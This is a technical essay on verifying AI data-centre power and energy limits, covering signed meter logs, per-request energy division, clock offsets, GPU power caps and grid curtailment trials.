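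The method in Elastic's *Downsampling concepts* is better suited to evidence. For each interval it keeps the minimum, maximum, sum and number of readings, or the last value for energy counters, then deletes the originals. Elastic now also offers the last-reading method to customers who want to save the most space, so a record-keeping rule should specify which method an operator must use.

The verifier can calculate the mean from the sum and the number of readings, and then use the mean to calculate energy. The verifier can also use the number of readings to find gaps. If a five-minute interval should contain 300 readings but has 180, two minutes of data are missing.

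The minimum is useful for limits on total time above a cap. Let $a$ be the minimum, $m$ the mean and $c$ the cap, and suppose a fraction $p$ of the readings was above $c$. The rest were at least $a$, so the mean is at least $pc + (1-p)a$. Rearranging gives

$$p \le \frac{m - a}{c - a}.$$

In the example, $p$ is at most $(8.1 - 8)/(10 - 8) = 5\%$, or 15 seconds out of five minutes. That is well within an allowance of 60 seconds per hour if the server stayed below the cap for the rest of the hour. Without the minimum, the verifier would have to allow for the other readings being zero, and the bound would rise to 81%, or about four minutes.

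The maximum also helps with sliding averages. In the earlier example, with energy readings five minutes apart and an average of 8.5 kW, a 15-minute window could have averaged up to 9.7 kW. If the log also shows that power never exceeded 8.8 kW in the intervals that the window only partly covers, the highest possible average falls to 8.6 kW and the server complies.

Even with all four numbers, a thinned log no longer contains the order of events within an interval, so the verifier can't check a limit on how fast power changes or look for the once-a-second rhythm of a training run. Thinning each GPU's log separately can also overstate their combined peak. If eight GPUs each reached 1 kW at different moments, their maxima add up to 8 kW, although their combined power may never have come close to that. The operator should add the readings together before thinning them.

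Logs can also lose detail sooner than a verifier expects. According to Exoscale, a cloud provider, the monitoring tool Thanos creates five-minute summaries after 40 hours and hourly ones after ten days. Thanos keeps the raw data alongside the summaries until a retention rule deletes it. An operator with a month-long compliance period should set that rule to keep the raw data until the verifier has finished.

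### Hashes, signatures and time stamps

To detect changes to a log, a verifier can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each row's hash also covers the hash of the row before it:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\, r_k),$$

where $r_k$ is row $k$ and $H$ is the hash function. If the operator edits or deletes one row, every later hash changes. But an operator who holds the whole log can simply recompute the chain from that row on, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent hash. If the verifier receives the latest hash every hour, the operator can rewrite no more than the current hour without detection.

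A digital signature ties the record to a particular meter. The meter signs each reading with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Electric-car charging in Germany already works this way, so that customers can check their bills. *Open Charge Metering Format*, by Mull and Müller, describes a signed record that includes the meter's serial number, the time and whether the clock was synchronised, any error states, and a record number that rises by one with each record. Checking software must reject a series if someone has removed or added a record, or if the records come from different meters.

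The operator could still sign false readings with its own key, so the verifier needs to know which key belongs to the meter. Open Charge Alliance's *Signed Meter Values in OCPP* (2025) explains that German charging stations display the public key on the meter's body and a federal agency keeps a public database of the keys.

Signing takes time, which limits how often a meter can do it. Open Charge Alliance mentions reports of some meters taking up to 30 seconds in exceptional cases. This delay hardly matters for an energy budget, which needs only two signed counter readings per period. A peak cap may need 20 readings per second, so a practical meter would probably chain the rows together with hashes and sign only the latest hash, perhaps once a minute. Thinning the log also invalidates signatures. In the charging format, adding even a space to the signed data makes the check fail, so a signature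 on the raw readings can't be used to verify their maximum and mean once the readings themselves are gone. The meter should sign the summaries too, or the verifier should check the raw log before the operator thins it.

A signature proves that the record has not changed since the holder of the key signed it, but not that the sensor was right. A meter with a faulty resistor or a false calibration offset will still sign its wrong readings. The German system requires calibration separately. Certification lasts between 4 and 16 years depending on the type of equipment, and a charging station whose certification has expired no longer conforms, even if its signatures are still valid.

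A signature does not prove when the meter took a reading if the operator can set the meter's clock. A trusted time stamp partly solves this. An outside service signs the record's hash together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. The verifier can also send the meter a random number and require the next signed reading to include it, which proves that the record is not older than it appears.

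*TokenPowerSandbox* (Niu, 2026) applies some of these ideas to AI inference. The system measures the energy that an H100 GPU uses while serving a language model. It reads the GPU's energy counter immediately before and after the requests, so that start-up and warm-up don't count. It also samples power every 100 milliseconds and records the software and model versions and the power limit that the GPU reports. It then seals the results in a manifest that lists the hash of every file. The paper states that the measurements cover only the GPU.

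The system also predicts energy use, and it freezes and hashes the predictions before the measurements begin. Its checking program rejects a comparison if the predictions were made after that point or if any hash differs. A compliance scheme could likewise fix the formula, the measurement boundary and the checking program before the period starts, so that neither party could choose between fixed and sliding windows after seeing the readings.

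When Niu collected data from 72 runs comparing different server settings, all 190 hashed entries passed the check. The archive of detailed readings is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the check. The surviving summary records are enough to recalculate the published results, but they would not be enough to verify compliance with a peak cap, where the dispute might be about a single reading. Operators bound by a limit should therefore have to store the data as well as the hashes, preferably with a second copy outside their control.

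### Who controls the meter?

The sensors built into GPUs are cheap to use and measure each GPU separately. But their readings pass through firmware, a driver and a logging program, and the operator may be able to change all three. A separate meter on the power feed can't measure each GPU separately, but the verifier or an independent laboratory can install it in a sealed case.

Much of the published research relies on built-in sensors. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy per operation using the A100's own telemetry, although they expect a real verifier to read a meter added to the power feed. Nvidia has not published an accuracy figure for the A100's counter, so they used the ±5% documented for much older GPUs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured outside the chip, using current sensors from the company Amodo Design on an H200's power supply. It cites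 a dataset of H200 traces whose name gives a rate of 10 MHz, or ten million readings per second, far faster than any sensor reading a GPU gives its users.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes power as difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, which is true of the current in the cable, but a number in a log is easy to change. The report therefore bases trust in a measurement on whether it is taken inside a secure enclosure and how much it relies on components that are open to attack or hard to audit.

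*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes advantages of both approaches for agreements between states. Security features inside the chips could reveal the most about how the chips are used, but a state would have to trust the supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. External sensors could go onto existing hardware after both sides had inspected them, but suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures still have to be developed. Operators may object that a meter precise enough to identify workloads could expose confidential ones, so the report calls for strict vetting of the devices and limits on what they can do.

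Legal ownership of the meter matters less than who can open its case, change its firmware or reach its signing key. An operator could own a meter and still be unable to tamper with it without leaving signs, just as a household can't secretly tamper with a sealed electricity meter. The wiring needs protection too. If a server draws its 10.3 kW equally from two feeds and only one has a meter, the log will show about 5.2 kW, even though the readings are authentic.

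Using both kinds of meter makes tampering harder. Suppose the verifier knows that losses and components other than the GPUs account for between 1.8 and 3.0 kW of the example server's power. If the sealed meter at the wall reads 10.3 kW and the operator's GPU logs add up to 5.6 kW, the difference is 4.7 kW, so at least one of the records must be wrong. The operator could escape this check only by falsifying both records consistently or by keeping the changes small enough that the difference stays within the expected range.

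### Agreement between independent checkers

Two parties with the same authentic log can still reach different verdicts if their checking programs differ. One safeguard is to write the rule in several programs and compare the results. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) did this in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, using rules from the EU's data-protection law rather than limits on power. The rules apply to AI agents that handle customers' data, and one forbids sending a marketing email unless the customer has already consented.

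The researchers wrote the rules in Python for use while the agent runs, and in Rego, a language for machine-readable policies, so that an auditor could check stored logs with standard software. The two programs gave the same results on all 720 test logs. A third version, in a temporal logic that the existing tool MonPoly can check, matched the Python program's results on all 400 logs the researchers tested with both.

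This is good evidence that the programs implement the same rules, but it can't show that the logs were correct. The monitor depends on software that labels the kinds of personal data in each message. When the researchers made this software miss 10% of the labels, the Python monitor missed up to 12% of violations in some categories, and when it missed half the labels, the monitor missed up to 60%. Checkers that read the same faulty log would probably all reach the same wrong verdicts. For a power limit, a wrong measurement boundary would have this effect.

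Agreement is also weaker evidence when one team writes all the programs, as here, because the team may have misread the rule the same way each time. For a power limit, the operator and the verifier could each write a checker from the contract's wording, without seeing the other's, and run both on old or invented logs before the limit takes effect. If one checker uses fixed windows and the other uses sliding ones, some logs will pass one and fail the other, and the parties can correct the wording before any penalty depends on it.

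## Can an energy limit per request be checked?

A verifier can check a limit on the average energy per request using an energy counter and a reliable count of requests. A limit on each request is harder to check because requests served together share one meter reading, and the same request can pass under one rule for dividing that reading among them and fail under another.

### Dividing a batch's energy

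The simplest rule divides the batch's energy equally among its requests. Other rules divide it in proportion to each request's tokens, its time in the batch, or the energy it would have used if served alone.

The extra energy a request causes depends on which requests were already running. This complicates assigning each request the extra energy it caused, even though that may seem fairer. Suppose request A would use 600 J alone, request B would use 900 J alone, and the two together use 1,000 J because they share the work of fetching the model's weights. A adds 600 J if it joins first and 100 J if it joins second. B adds 900 J or 400 J. Assigning each request only the energy it adds when it joins second would account for just 500 of the 1,000 J. The usual solution, which economists call the Shapley value, averages the energy each request adds over every possible joining order. This assigns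 350 J to A and 650 J to B.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JouleShare*, measured these averages for real requests. They took batches of eight and ran every possible subset separately, which required 255 runs per batch. The table shows four of the eight requests from the batch in which division by tokens went furthest wrong. It ran on an Nvidia A800 GPU and used 3,601 J. (The equal shares and the shares by answer tokens are calculated from the batch's total and token counts.)

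| Request | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Equal shares | By all tokens | By answer tokens | By energy alone | Average extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,254 | 377 | 450 J | 2,528 J | 661 J | 706 J | 975 J |
| B | 1,017 | 512 | 450 J | 448 J | 898 J | 869 J | 932 J |
| C | 39 | 376 | 450 J | 122 J | 660 J | 662 J | 533 J |
| D | 36 | 38 | 450 J | 22 J | 67 J | 65 J | 30 J |

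Under a limit of 1,000 J per request, A fails if the rule counts all tokens and passes under every other rule. Under a limit of 500 J, C passes easily if the rule counts all tokens but fails if it uses average extra energy. Counting all tokens treats a prompt token as if it used as much energy as an answer token, although prefill uses much less energy per token than decode. Dividing by answer tokens is close to dividing by time spent decoding, since each decode step produces one token for every unfinished request.

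Some verdicts don't depend on the rule for dividing the batch's energy among its requests. If the shares add up to the total and none is negative, no request in this batch can exceed a limit of 3,601 J or more, and at least one must exceed any limit below 450 J. For limits between those two figures, the verdict depends on the rule, so the contract has to specify one.

Luo and colleagues call the average extra energy "ground truth". The energy of each subset is measured, but averaging over all orders is a convention about fairness that measurement can't confirm. The average also depends on when requests arrive. When the same eight requests arrived half a second apart instead of together, the energy attributed to D rose from 30 to 146 J, so D could break a 100 J limit because of when other people's requests arrived.

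The method is also impractical for production, because a batch of thirty requests has more than a billion subsets and the operator would have to rerun every one. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict each request's share of the energy from token counts. Across 80 batches, the model assigned about 6% of the energy to the wrong requests when they started together and 9% when they arrived at intervals. Dividing the energy in proportion to total tokens misassigned about 22% and 23%, respectively. A simpler version of the model that used only prompt and answer token counts did almost as well as the full one. A fixed formula of that kind seems best for a contract, because both parties can recompute the shares from the request log.

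A limit on the average avoids the problem, because every rule whose shares add up to the total gives the same average, which is 450 J per request in the example. But the operator can lower the average by sending the server many tiny requests of its own, so the contract should count only requests from customers.

### Idle power, processors and cooling

Luo and colleagues subtract the GPU's idle power before dividing the rest among requests, because they reason that the GPU would draw it whichever requests were running. This is reasonable for comparing requests, but it can leave out a large part of the energy when traffic is light. An H200 idles at about 121 W, so subtracting idle power removes about 484 J per request if one arrives every four seconds, but about 15 J if eight arrive every second.

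A limit on total consumption should include idle energy. Otherwise, an operator could keep many nearly unused GPUs running without increasing its reported energy use. The contract then also needs a rule for dividing idle energy among requests, such as equal shares for all requests served in the same hour.

Luo and colleagues also measure only the GPU. The server's processors and memory, and the site's cooling, serve all requests together, so their energy also has to be divided among requests. The easiest method is to multiply the GPU figure by a fixed factor, but the factor is uncertain. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that journalists had doubled GPU energy to cover everything else, while Google's own measurements gave a factor of 1.72.

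### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

Google's accounting shows how much the energy figure for a request depends on which equipment is counted. For May 2025, Elsworth and colleagues report 0.24 Wh (864 J) for the median text prompt in the Gemini apps. The AI chips in use account for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines kept ready for traffic spikes for 0.02 Wh. Cooling and other site overheads add another 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, users' devices and the network outside the data centre.

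A narrower method gave 0.10 Wh, so the same system would meet a limit of 0.2 Wh per prompt under the narrow method and exceed it under the full one. The measurement boundary explains only part of the gap, because the narrow method also used only the most efficient tenth of data centres, which lowered the figure for the chips alone from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh.

To calculate these figures, Google measures power at the machines' power supplies, adds up each model's energy use over a day or longer, and divides it by the number of prompts the model served. It then ranks the models by this average, finds the one that served the median prompt, and publishes that model's average. Google doesn't calculate each prompt's energy use, so the number of prompts that exceeded 0.24 Wh can't be determined from the published figure. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, those with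 very long texts or on little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. A limit on the median would not restrict those prompts.

Google's energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so a limit set at the 2024 level would soon have stopped restricting anything. In 2026, Google still cited the May 2025 analysis on its sustainability site. It warned that the figure would change with new models and user behaviour, and acknowledged that nobody had independently verified it.

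Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what the figure included. Mistral published the carbon emissions and water use of a typical answer. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* notes that these disclosures use different boundaries, workloads and units. A 2026 Microsoft study by Oviedo and colleagues, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient deployments, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. This estimate comes from a model of such deployments, so it can help judge whether a proposed limit is realistic but can't show whether any operator met one.

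### How energy per token depends on load

A limit on energy per token would allow longer answers to use more energy, which might be fairer than a limit per request, but batching makes energy per token depend heavily on traffic. Wang and colleagues found that energy per generated token fell by an average factor of 45, from 3.9 to 0.088 J, as the number of requests in progress rose from 1 to 256. The factor ranged from 17 to 72, depending on the model and GPU. A fixed limit of 1 J per token would therefore fail many servers at night and pass the same servers at midday, with no change in their hardware or software.

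An operator could also meet such a limit by holding requests back until there are enough for a large batch, which would reduce the energy used per request but make users wait longer. In the same tests, the average time to complete a request was 5 to 6 seconds with up to 32 requests in progress, but 21 seconds with 256.

Software choices also affect the energy used per request. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.12 Wh per request for a model with 8 billion parameters running without batching in 32-bit arithmetic. With a 16-bit format, better serving software and evenly spaced requests, the figure fell to 0.0011 Wh, about 110 times less. A limit per request can reward real improvements like these, but the verifier can't separate them from the effect of traffic without knowing the load.

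Text length has a similar effect. *Determining Energy Efficiency Sweet Spots in Production LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of prompts and answers of 64 to 4,096 tokens on H100 GPUs. The most efficient combination of lengths was 33 times as efficient as the least. Short to medium prompts with medium-length answers did best, while long prompts and very short answers did worst.

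They also point out that some researchers calculate energy per token by dividing the energy by the number of tokens in the answer, while others count the prompt's tokens too. For 2,048-token prompts with 128-token answers, Wang and colleagues measured 0.89 J per answer token, or about 114 J per request. Dividing the same energy by all 2,176 tokens gives 0.05 J per token. The server would therefore exceed a limit of 0.3 J per token under the first definition but meet it under the second.

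A limit meant to test efficiency should therefore specify the definition and set separate ceilings for different loads and text lengths. Another option is to test the server under a fixed load with the same prompts each time, although this shows only what the server can do, not what it used last month.

### When the logs use different clocks

To find how much energy a GPU used during a request, the verifier takes the start and end times from the request log and adds up the power between them. If the two logs use different clocks, the verifier adds up the wrong stretch of the power log. An offset of $\delta$ seconds leaves out $\delta$ seconds of power at one end of the request and includes $\delta$ seconds too many at the other. The error is largest when power is at its highest in one of those stretches and at its lowest in the other:

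$$|\text{energy error}| \le \delta\,(P_{\max} - P_{\min}).$$

In the bursty replay by Wang and colleagues, the power draw of a pair of H200s switched between about 280 W and 1.1 kW. An offset of 0.1 seconds could therefore cause an error of 82 J, and an offset of one second an error of 820 J. For example, a batch that keeps the pair at 1.1 kW for four seconds uses 4.4 kJ, but with a one-second offset the log could show only 3.6 kJ. With steady traffic, power stayed within a band of about 20 W for 90% of the time, so a one-second offset would usually cause an error of no more than about 20 J.

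Smoothed power readings can cause the same kind of error even if the clocks agree. An average over the past second lags behind the true power by about half a second, which has roughly the same effect as a clock that is half a second slow. An energy counter that updates quickly avoids this lag.

Niu and colleagues address the clock problem by using shared time stamps for the readings from all the meters. If the logs come from separate machines, the verifier could send a test request to an idle server at a known time and look for the rise in power. This would reveal the clock offset to within about one sampling interval, if the readings are not smoothed.

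Offsets matter much less for averages over long periods. An error of 820 J is about 0.0002 kWh, which is negligible against an hourly budget of 8 kWh. The error is also negligible for an average over thousands of requests, which is another reason to prefer a limit on the average.

### Predicting power from the request log

A verifier with both logs can also work in the other direction, by calculating how much power the logged requests should have drawn and comparing the result with the meter. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula for this. Leaving out its adjustments for clock speed and number format, the power of $G$ GPUs serving at least one request is

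$$P = G\left(P_0 + \frac{S}{1 + e^{-z}}\right),$$

where $P_0$ is the idle power of one GPU and $S$ is the most that work can add to it. The load index $z$ depends on the size of the model on each GPU, the number of requests in progress and their length. As $z$ rises, power levels off near the GPU's limit.

The formula's median error in estimating a server's mean total GPU power was 2.7% across the 253 runs used to fit it. The error exceeded 5% in about a third of these runs. On sets of runs held out of the fit, the median error ranged from 1.3% to 6.1%. The formula also tracked second-to-second changes in power fairly well when the researchers replayed recorded user traffic, with a median correlation of 0.83.

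A large mismatch between measured and predicted power shows that the request log, the power log or the formula's assumptions are wrong, but not which. Power above the prediction could come from requests missing from the log, a larger model than the operator declared, or a server with a higher idle draw than assumed. Power below the prediction could mean that the operator invented requests, but 8-bit or 4-bit weights can also lower power by up to 20% on H100s and H200s. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model under constant load, the formula predicted about 10% too much power even though the logs were correct. The verifier should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to ask for the server's settings, not as proof of a breach.

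A match is also weak evidence that the request log is complete, because a busy GPU draws little extra power for extra requests. With the fitted values for an H200 running a model with 8 billion parameters, and an average of 512 tokens held in memory per request, the formula gives:

| Requests in progress | Predicted power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 121 W |
| 1 | 500 W |
| 32 | 612 W |
| 64 | 656 W |
| 128 | 689 W |

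An operator could appear to meet a per-request limit by logging requests that never ran. Logging 128 requests when only 64 ran would halve the apparent energy per request, yet power would be only about 5% below the prediction, and many honestly logged runs were off by as much. Hiding requests would be equally hard to detect, since running 128 and logging only 64 would put power about 5% above the prediction. But that would double the apparent energy per request, so a per-request limit gives the operator no reason to do it. Billing records or customers' own counts would be better evidence of how many requests the server handled.

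## Does setting a power cap show that the limit was kept?

Setting a power cap on a GPU does not show that power stayed within a limit. Power can briefly exceed the cap, and the cap does not limit the rest of the server. During much of inference the cap has no effect, because the GPU draws less power than the cap allows. A verifier therefore needs measured power as well as the cap setting.

### How a cap holds power down

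A GPU enforces its power cap with a control loop that compares average power over a short recent period with the cap. If power is too high, the loop lowers the chip's clock speed and voltage. If power is below the cap, the loop raises them until power reaches the cap or the clock reaches its maximum. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interval between adjustments as one to a few milliseconds.

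Slowing the clock reduces power because the power a chip uses to switch its circuits is proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage. Voltage rises roughly in proportion to frequency, so this part of the power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency, as Liu, Zapater and colleagues explain in *GreenLLM* (2025). Slowing the clock by 20% cuts it by about half. The rest of the GPU's power falls much less. When Ma and colleagues reduced the clock to a fifth of its top speed during decode, total power fell by only about a third. An operator can therefore set a cap so low that the control loop cannot reach it by slowing the clock.

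### Why power can briefly exceed the cap

The loop reacts to power the chip has already drawn. A language model runs as a sequence of small GPU programs, many lasting between a few hundred microseconds and a few milliseconds, and some do far more arithmetic than others. During a light program, the loop raises the clock speed. If a heavy program follows, it starts at too high a clock speed, and power exceeds the cap until the next adjustment.

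Jain and colleagues measured the power draw of an AMD MI300X, rated at 750 W, about once a millisecond. While the GPU served a 14-billion-parameter model, its power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds, but the one-millisecond readings repeatedly rose above 750 W, mostly during prefill. Across the AI programs they tested, about 80% of the peaks were no more than 1.2 times the rating. The highest reached 1.7 times the rating, or about 1,275 W, but fewer than 1% were that high. Each reading was an average over about a millisecond, so shorter peaks would have been higher than the readings show.

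The hardware is built to tolerate such peaks. Jain and colleagues cite a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, which allows higher power for shorter times:

| Longest duration | Multiple of rated power | For a 750 W GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds | 2 | 1,500 W |
| 2 milliseconds | 1.7 | 1,275 W |
| 5 milliseconds | 1.5 | 1,125 W |
| 10 milliseconds | 1.25 | 938 W |
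| 20 milliseconds | 1.1 | 825 W |
| Unlimited | 1 | 750 W |

Power averaged over one second must also stay within the rating. So a GPU can follow its cap as designed and still break a rule that power may never exceed 750 W. If the rule applies to averages over a second or longer, a working cap is much better evidence of compliance.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) warns that power caps act on smoothed readings. A cap can therefore miss the same fast peaks that the GPU's log misses. The log may also share the cap's calibration error. If both rely on a sensor that reads 5% low, a GPU with a 700 W cap can steadily draw about 737 W while its log shows 700 W.

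### GPU caps leave out the rest of the server

The two-GPU Blackwell server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* drew an average of 1,406 W while a language model worked on programming tasks. The GPUs drew only 785 W of this, the CPUs and memory 347 W, and the fans, power conversion and other parts the remaining 274 W. Changing the GPU power caps had little effect on the power drawn by the other parts. When the model ran tests or shell commands, GPU power fell from about 800 W to 150 W, but the CPUs stayed busy.

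Suppose the operator of the example server, which has a 10 kW limit, caps each of its eight GPUs at 1,000 W. The caps add up to 8 kW, but the other components and the supply losses add between 1.8 and 3.0 kW, so the server could draw up to 11 kW at the wall. To keep its average power within 10 kW, the operator would have to cap each GPU at 875 W, and brief peaks could still exceed that limit. *Where Does the Energy Go?* covers only one machine, and the GPUs' share of power will differ on others, so the allowance for other components has to come from measurements of the server in question.

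### What the log fields prove

A log needs separate fields to give evidence that the operator set a power cap, that the cap was slowing the GPU, and that power stayed within the limit.

| Claim | Log fields | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The cap was configured | Power limit read back from each GPU, with the time of every change | Whether the GPU stayed below it, and what the rest of the server drew |
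| The cap was active | Throttle reasons, which state why the clock is below its maximum | How far power rose before the GPU slowed down |
| Power stayed within the limit | Power readings or energy counter, at the boundary the rule names | Peaks between readings and errors in the meter |

Reading the cap back from the GPU is better evidence than a record of the command that set it, because the command may have failed. But even a correct readback shows the cap at only one moment. An operator could raise the cap to 700 W between hourly readbacks of 600 W, so the log needs to record every change.

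A drop in clock speed doesn't prove that the cap was active. In single-request decode, Ma and colleagues found that the H200's clock stayed at about 1,830 MHz in 13 of 15 combinations of model and cap. In the other two it ran at 1,590 MHz, although the GPU drew only 192 W under a 420 W cap in one and 150 W under a 600 W cap in the other. They attribute the difference to variation in the firmware's choice of clock. Heat can also slow a GPU. The throttle reasons distinguish these cases. The serving logs of Wang and colleagues already include throttle counters, along with power, energy and clock speed.

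A level power trace does not prove that the limit was kept, either. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, power levelled off at about 400 W per card as requests arrived faster, although the cards can draw up to 600 W.

The cap setting can still help where power readings are missing. In an earlier example, the log had a two-minute gap, in which the server could have used up to 0.4 kWh because it can draw 12 kW. Suppose a trusted record shows that all eight GPUs had 700 W caps throughout the gap. The rest of the server draws at most 3.0 kW, so the server averaged no more than 8.6 kW and used at most 0.29 kWh during the gap. If the log shows 7.7 kWh for the rest of the hour, the total is at most 7.99 kWh, and the server kept within its 8 kWh budget. Without the cap record, the total could be as high as 8.1 kWh, so the log could not show whether the server had kept within its budget.

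### Inference under a cap

Whether a cap affects inference depends on the batch size and the length of the answers. The H200 results below come from Ma and colleagues, and the RTX PRO 6000 results from *Where Does the Energy Go?*

| Workload | GPU | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one request at a time | H200 | 280–700 W | Drew 150–215 W; speed varied by less than 2% |
| Decode, large batch and long answers | H200 | 280 W | Speed fell by up to 44% |
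| Mathematical reasoning, one request at a time | RTX PRO 6000 | 400–600 W | About 48 tokens per second throughout |
| Mathematical reasoning, one request at a time | RTX PRO 6000 | 300 W | Speed fell to about a third |

In the reasoning test, each card drew about 420 W when the cap allowed it, so caps of 500 and 600 W had no effect. A 400 W cap lowered power without slowing the answers, because decode spends much of its time waiting for memory. At 300 W the clock became too slow to maintain that speed, and energy per token rose to 2.5 times its level at 400 W.

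When a GPU draws 200 W under a 700 W cap, the verifier can conclude that power was low but not that the operator enforced a limit. Under the same cap, the GPU could draw more than three times as much if larger batches arrived the next day. At high load, the cap does hold power down, but it delays the extra work, so a verifier needs the request log to measure how much the cap slowed users' requests.

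### The Phoenix trial

Some data centres now lower their power use on request instead of observing a fixed cap. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested this on 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, and reported the trial in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) and in *Nature Energy* (2026). They used software from Emerald AI, where most of them work. The software could lower GPU caps, pause jobs or give a job fewer GPUs.

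Two local utilities helped set the terms. During each of two peaks in May 2025, the cluster had to draw 25% less than its average base load for three hours. It had 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up, and could not then exceed its earlier level. Colangelo and colleagues report that it met these terms both times. The software combined power caps with pausing jobs in one event but used no caps in the other, so a log of cap settings would have contained no evidence of that second reduction.

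The cluster ran a mixture of training, fine-tuning and inference. The researchers assigned each job to a tier that limited its loss of average throughput over three to six hours to 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. No job exceeded its limit in any of the 33 experiments. Live services such as real-time inference were in the 0% tier, and the software did not slow them. The trial is therefore good evidence that a cluster with plenty of deferrable work can cut its power, but it provides little evidence about a cluster that mainly answers users.

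The compliance check relied on GPU power from nvidia-smi, which excludes the rest of the servers and the cooling. If GPUs account for 60% of a server's power and the rest stays constant, cutting GPU power by 25% cuts the server's total power by only 15%. Pausing jobs probably also saved some CPU power, but a utility paying for the reduction would want readings from its own meter.

### Later trials

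A trial in London in December 2025 added rack meters. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) covers five days of the trial on 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, a cluster of about 130 kW. National Grid, which runs electricity networks in Britain, and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests to cut power, some without notice. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held a 10% reduction for more than ten hours, during which the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance.

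The partners report that the cluster met all 200-plus power targets in these requests. They checked the GPU readings against rack meters, which logged every 20 seconds or every minute. Adding the meters gives a better check on the size and duration of a reduction than GPU readings alone, but they log too slowly to time the fastest responses precisely. A meter that logs every 20 seconds takes only about two readings during a 40-second cut. All the listed workloads were fine-tuning jobs, so the London trial didn't test live inference either.

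Nvidia's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* mentions other trials in Chicago, Virginia and Portland, and a planned pilot at an Nvidia data centre in Santa Clara. Emerald AI, EPRI, Nvidia, PJM and the data-centre company Digital Realty have also announced a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, planned for 2026. At that size, the power used for cooling also matters, and a check based on GPU power would miss it.

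### Keeping inference running under a falling cap

*PowerSlider* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the live inference that the trials left out. Its system receives a power cap that changes over time and selects which GPUs to slow down. It runs prefill, a reasoning model's hidden "thinking" and its visible answer on separate groups of GPUs. It slows the answer stage first, because that stage can often run at little more than half the normal clock speed without losing much output. Some customers also agree to longer waits, such as up to three times the usual delay for at most 30% of an event.

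The main measure is the share of requests that meet their latency targets. For a reasoning workload on 128 GPUs with the cap 30% below normal, PowerSlider met the targets for 78.3% of the requests that had them, against 47.6% for the best of five alternatives. This result is probably simulated, because the researchers used real hardware for small clusters and a simulator for those of 64 GPUs or more. In a test with the cap 60% below normal, 90% of the most urgent requests finished within 89 seconds, close to the uncapped time. With systems that slowed every GPU equally, reaching 90% took over 750 seconds, mostly because of queueing.

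The results for a replayed emergency on California's grid are less clear. The paper's abstract gives an average of 92% of requests on target, and 54% when the cap was lowest, but its results section gives at least 98% all day.

PowerSlider also sets a hardware cap on every GPU, in case its own calculations are wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that power can exceed the limit for less than a second before the hardware cap takes effect. They call today's enforcement "firmware-mediated and opaque" and want caps with a guaranteed response time. In the replay, power exceeded the falling cap by about 0.5% during 4% of the event's seconds. That would breach a limit that applied at every moment, although a meter with a 0.5% error couldn't prove it. The excess would barely change a five-minute average.

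### Measuring a promised reduction

Curtailment contracts can set a ceiling on power use or require a reduction. A ceiling is much easier to check, because meter readings are enough. In a California programme that Li and colleagues describe, each customer chooses a level at least 15% below its peak demand and must stay under it during an event. Use above the level costs $6 per kilowatt-hour. If a site with a level of 8 MW uses 8.1 MWh in an hour-long event, it has used 100 kWh too much and owes $600.

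A promised reduction has to be compared with what the site would have drawn without the request. Grid operators estimate this and call the result the customer baseline load. If $B$ is the true baseline, $P$ the measured power and $e$ the fractional error in the estimate of $B$, the error in the reduction, as a fraction of the reduction itself, is

$$\frac{eB}{B-P}.$$

Suppose a site that would have drawn 10 MW bids a 2 MW reduction and cuts its power to 8 MW. If the estimated baseline is 5% too high, the site appears to have cut 2.5 MW, an error of 25%. According to *Semantic Technologies in Practical Demand Response* (2025), PJM's energy market requires a reduction within 20% of the amount bid. The site would fail this requirement even though it cut exactly what it bid, and a perfect power meter would not prevent the error.

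AI sites can be hard to predict this accurately. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) estimated the power use of 155,410 GPUs from 185 days of records published by Alibaba. The fleet's estimated demand grew by 39% between the first week and the last, so a baseline from old data would have been far too low. Demand also varied by an average of 3.4 MW within each day. The operator could have cut 3.6 MW, about 6% of the total, at once by stopping low-priority work, so an ordinary evening dip could be mistaken for a deliberate cut.

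The operator can also influence the baseline. If the baseline depends on power use in the hours before an event, running extra jobs during those hours makes the later reduction look larger. The parties can avoid this by agreeing before the event on a ceiling in watts, which they can check with a meter. They still need to estimate the baseline to decide what the ceiling is worth, but an error in that estimate no longer affects whether the operator complied.

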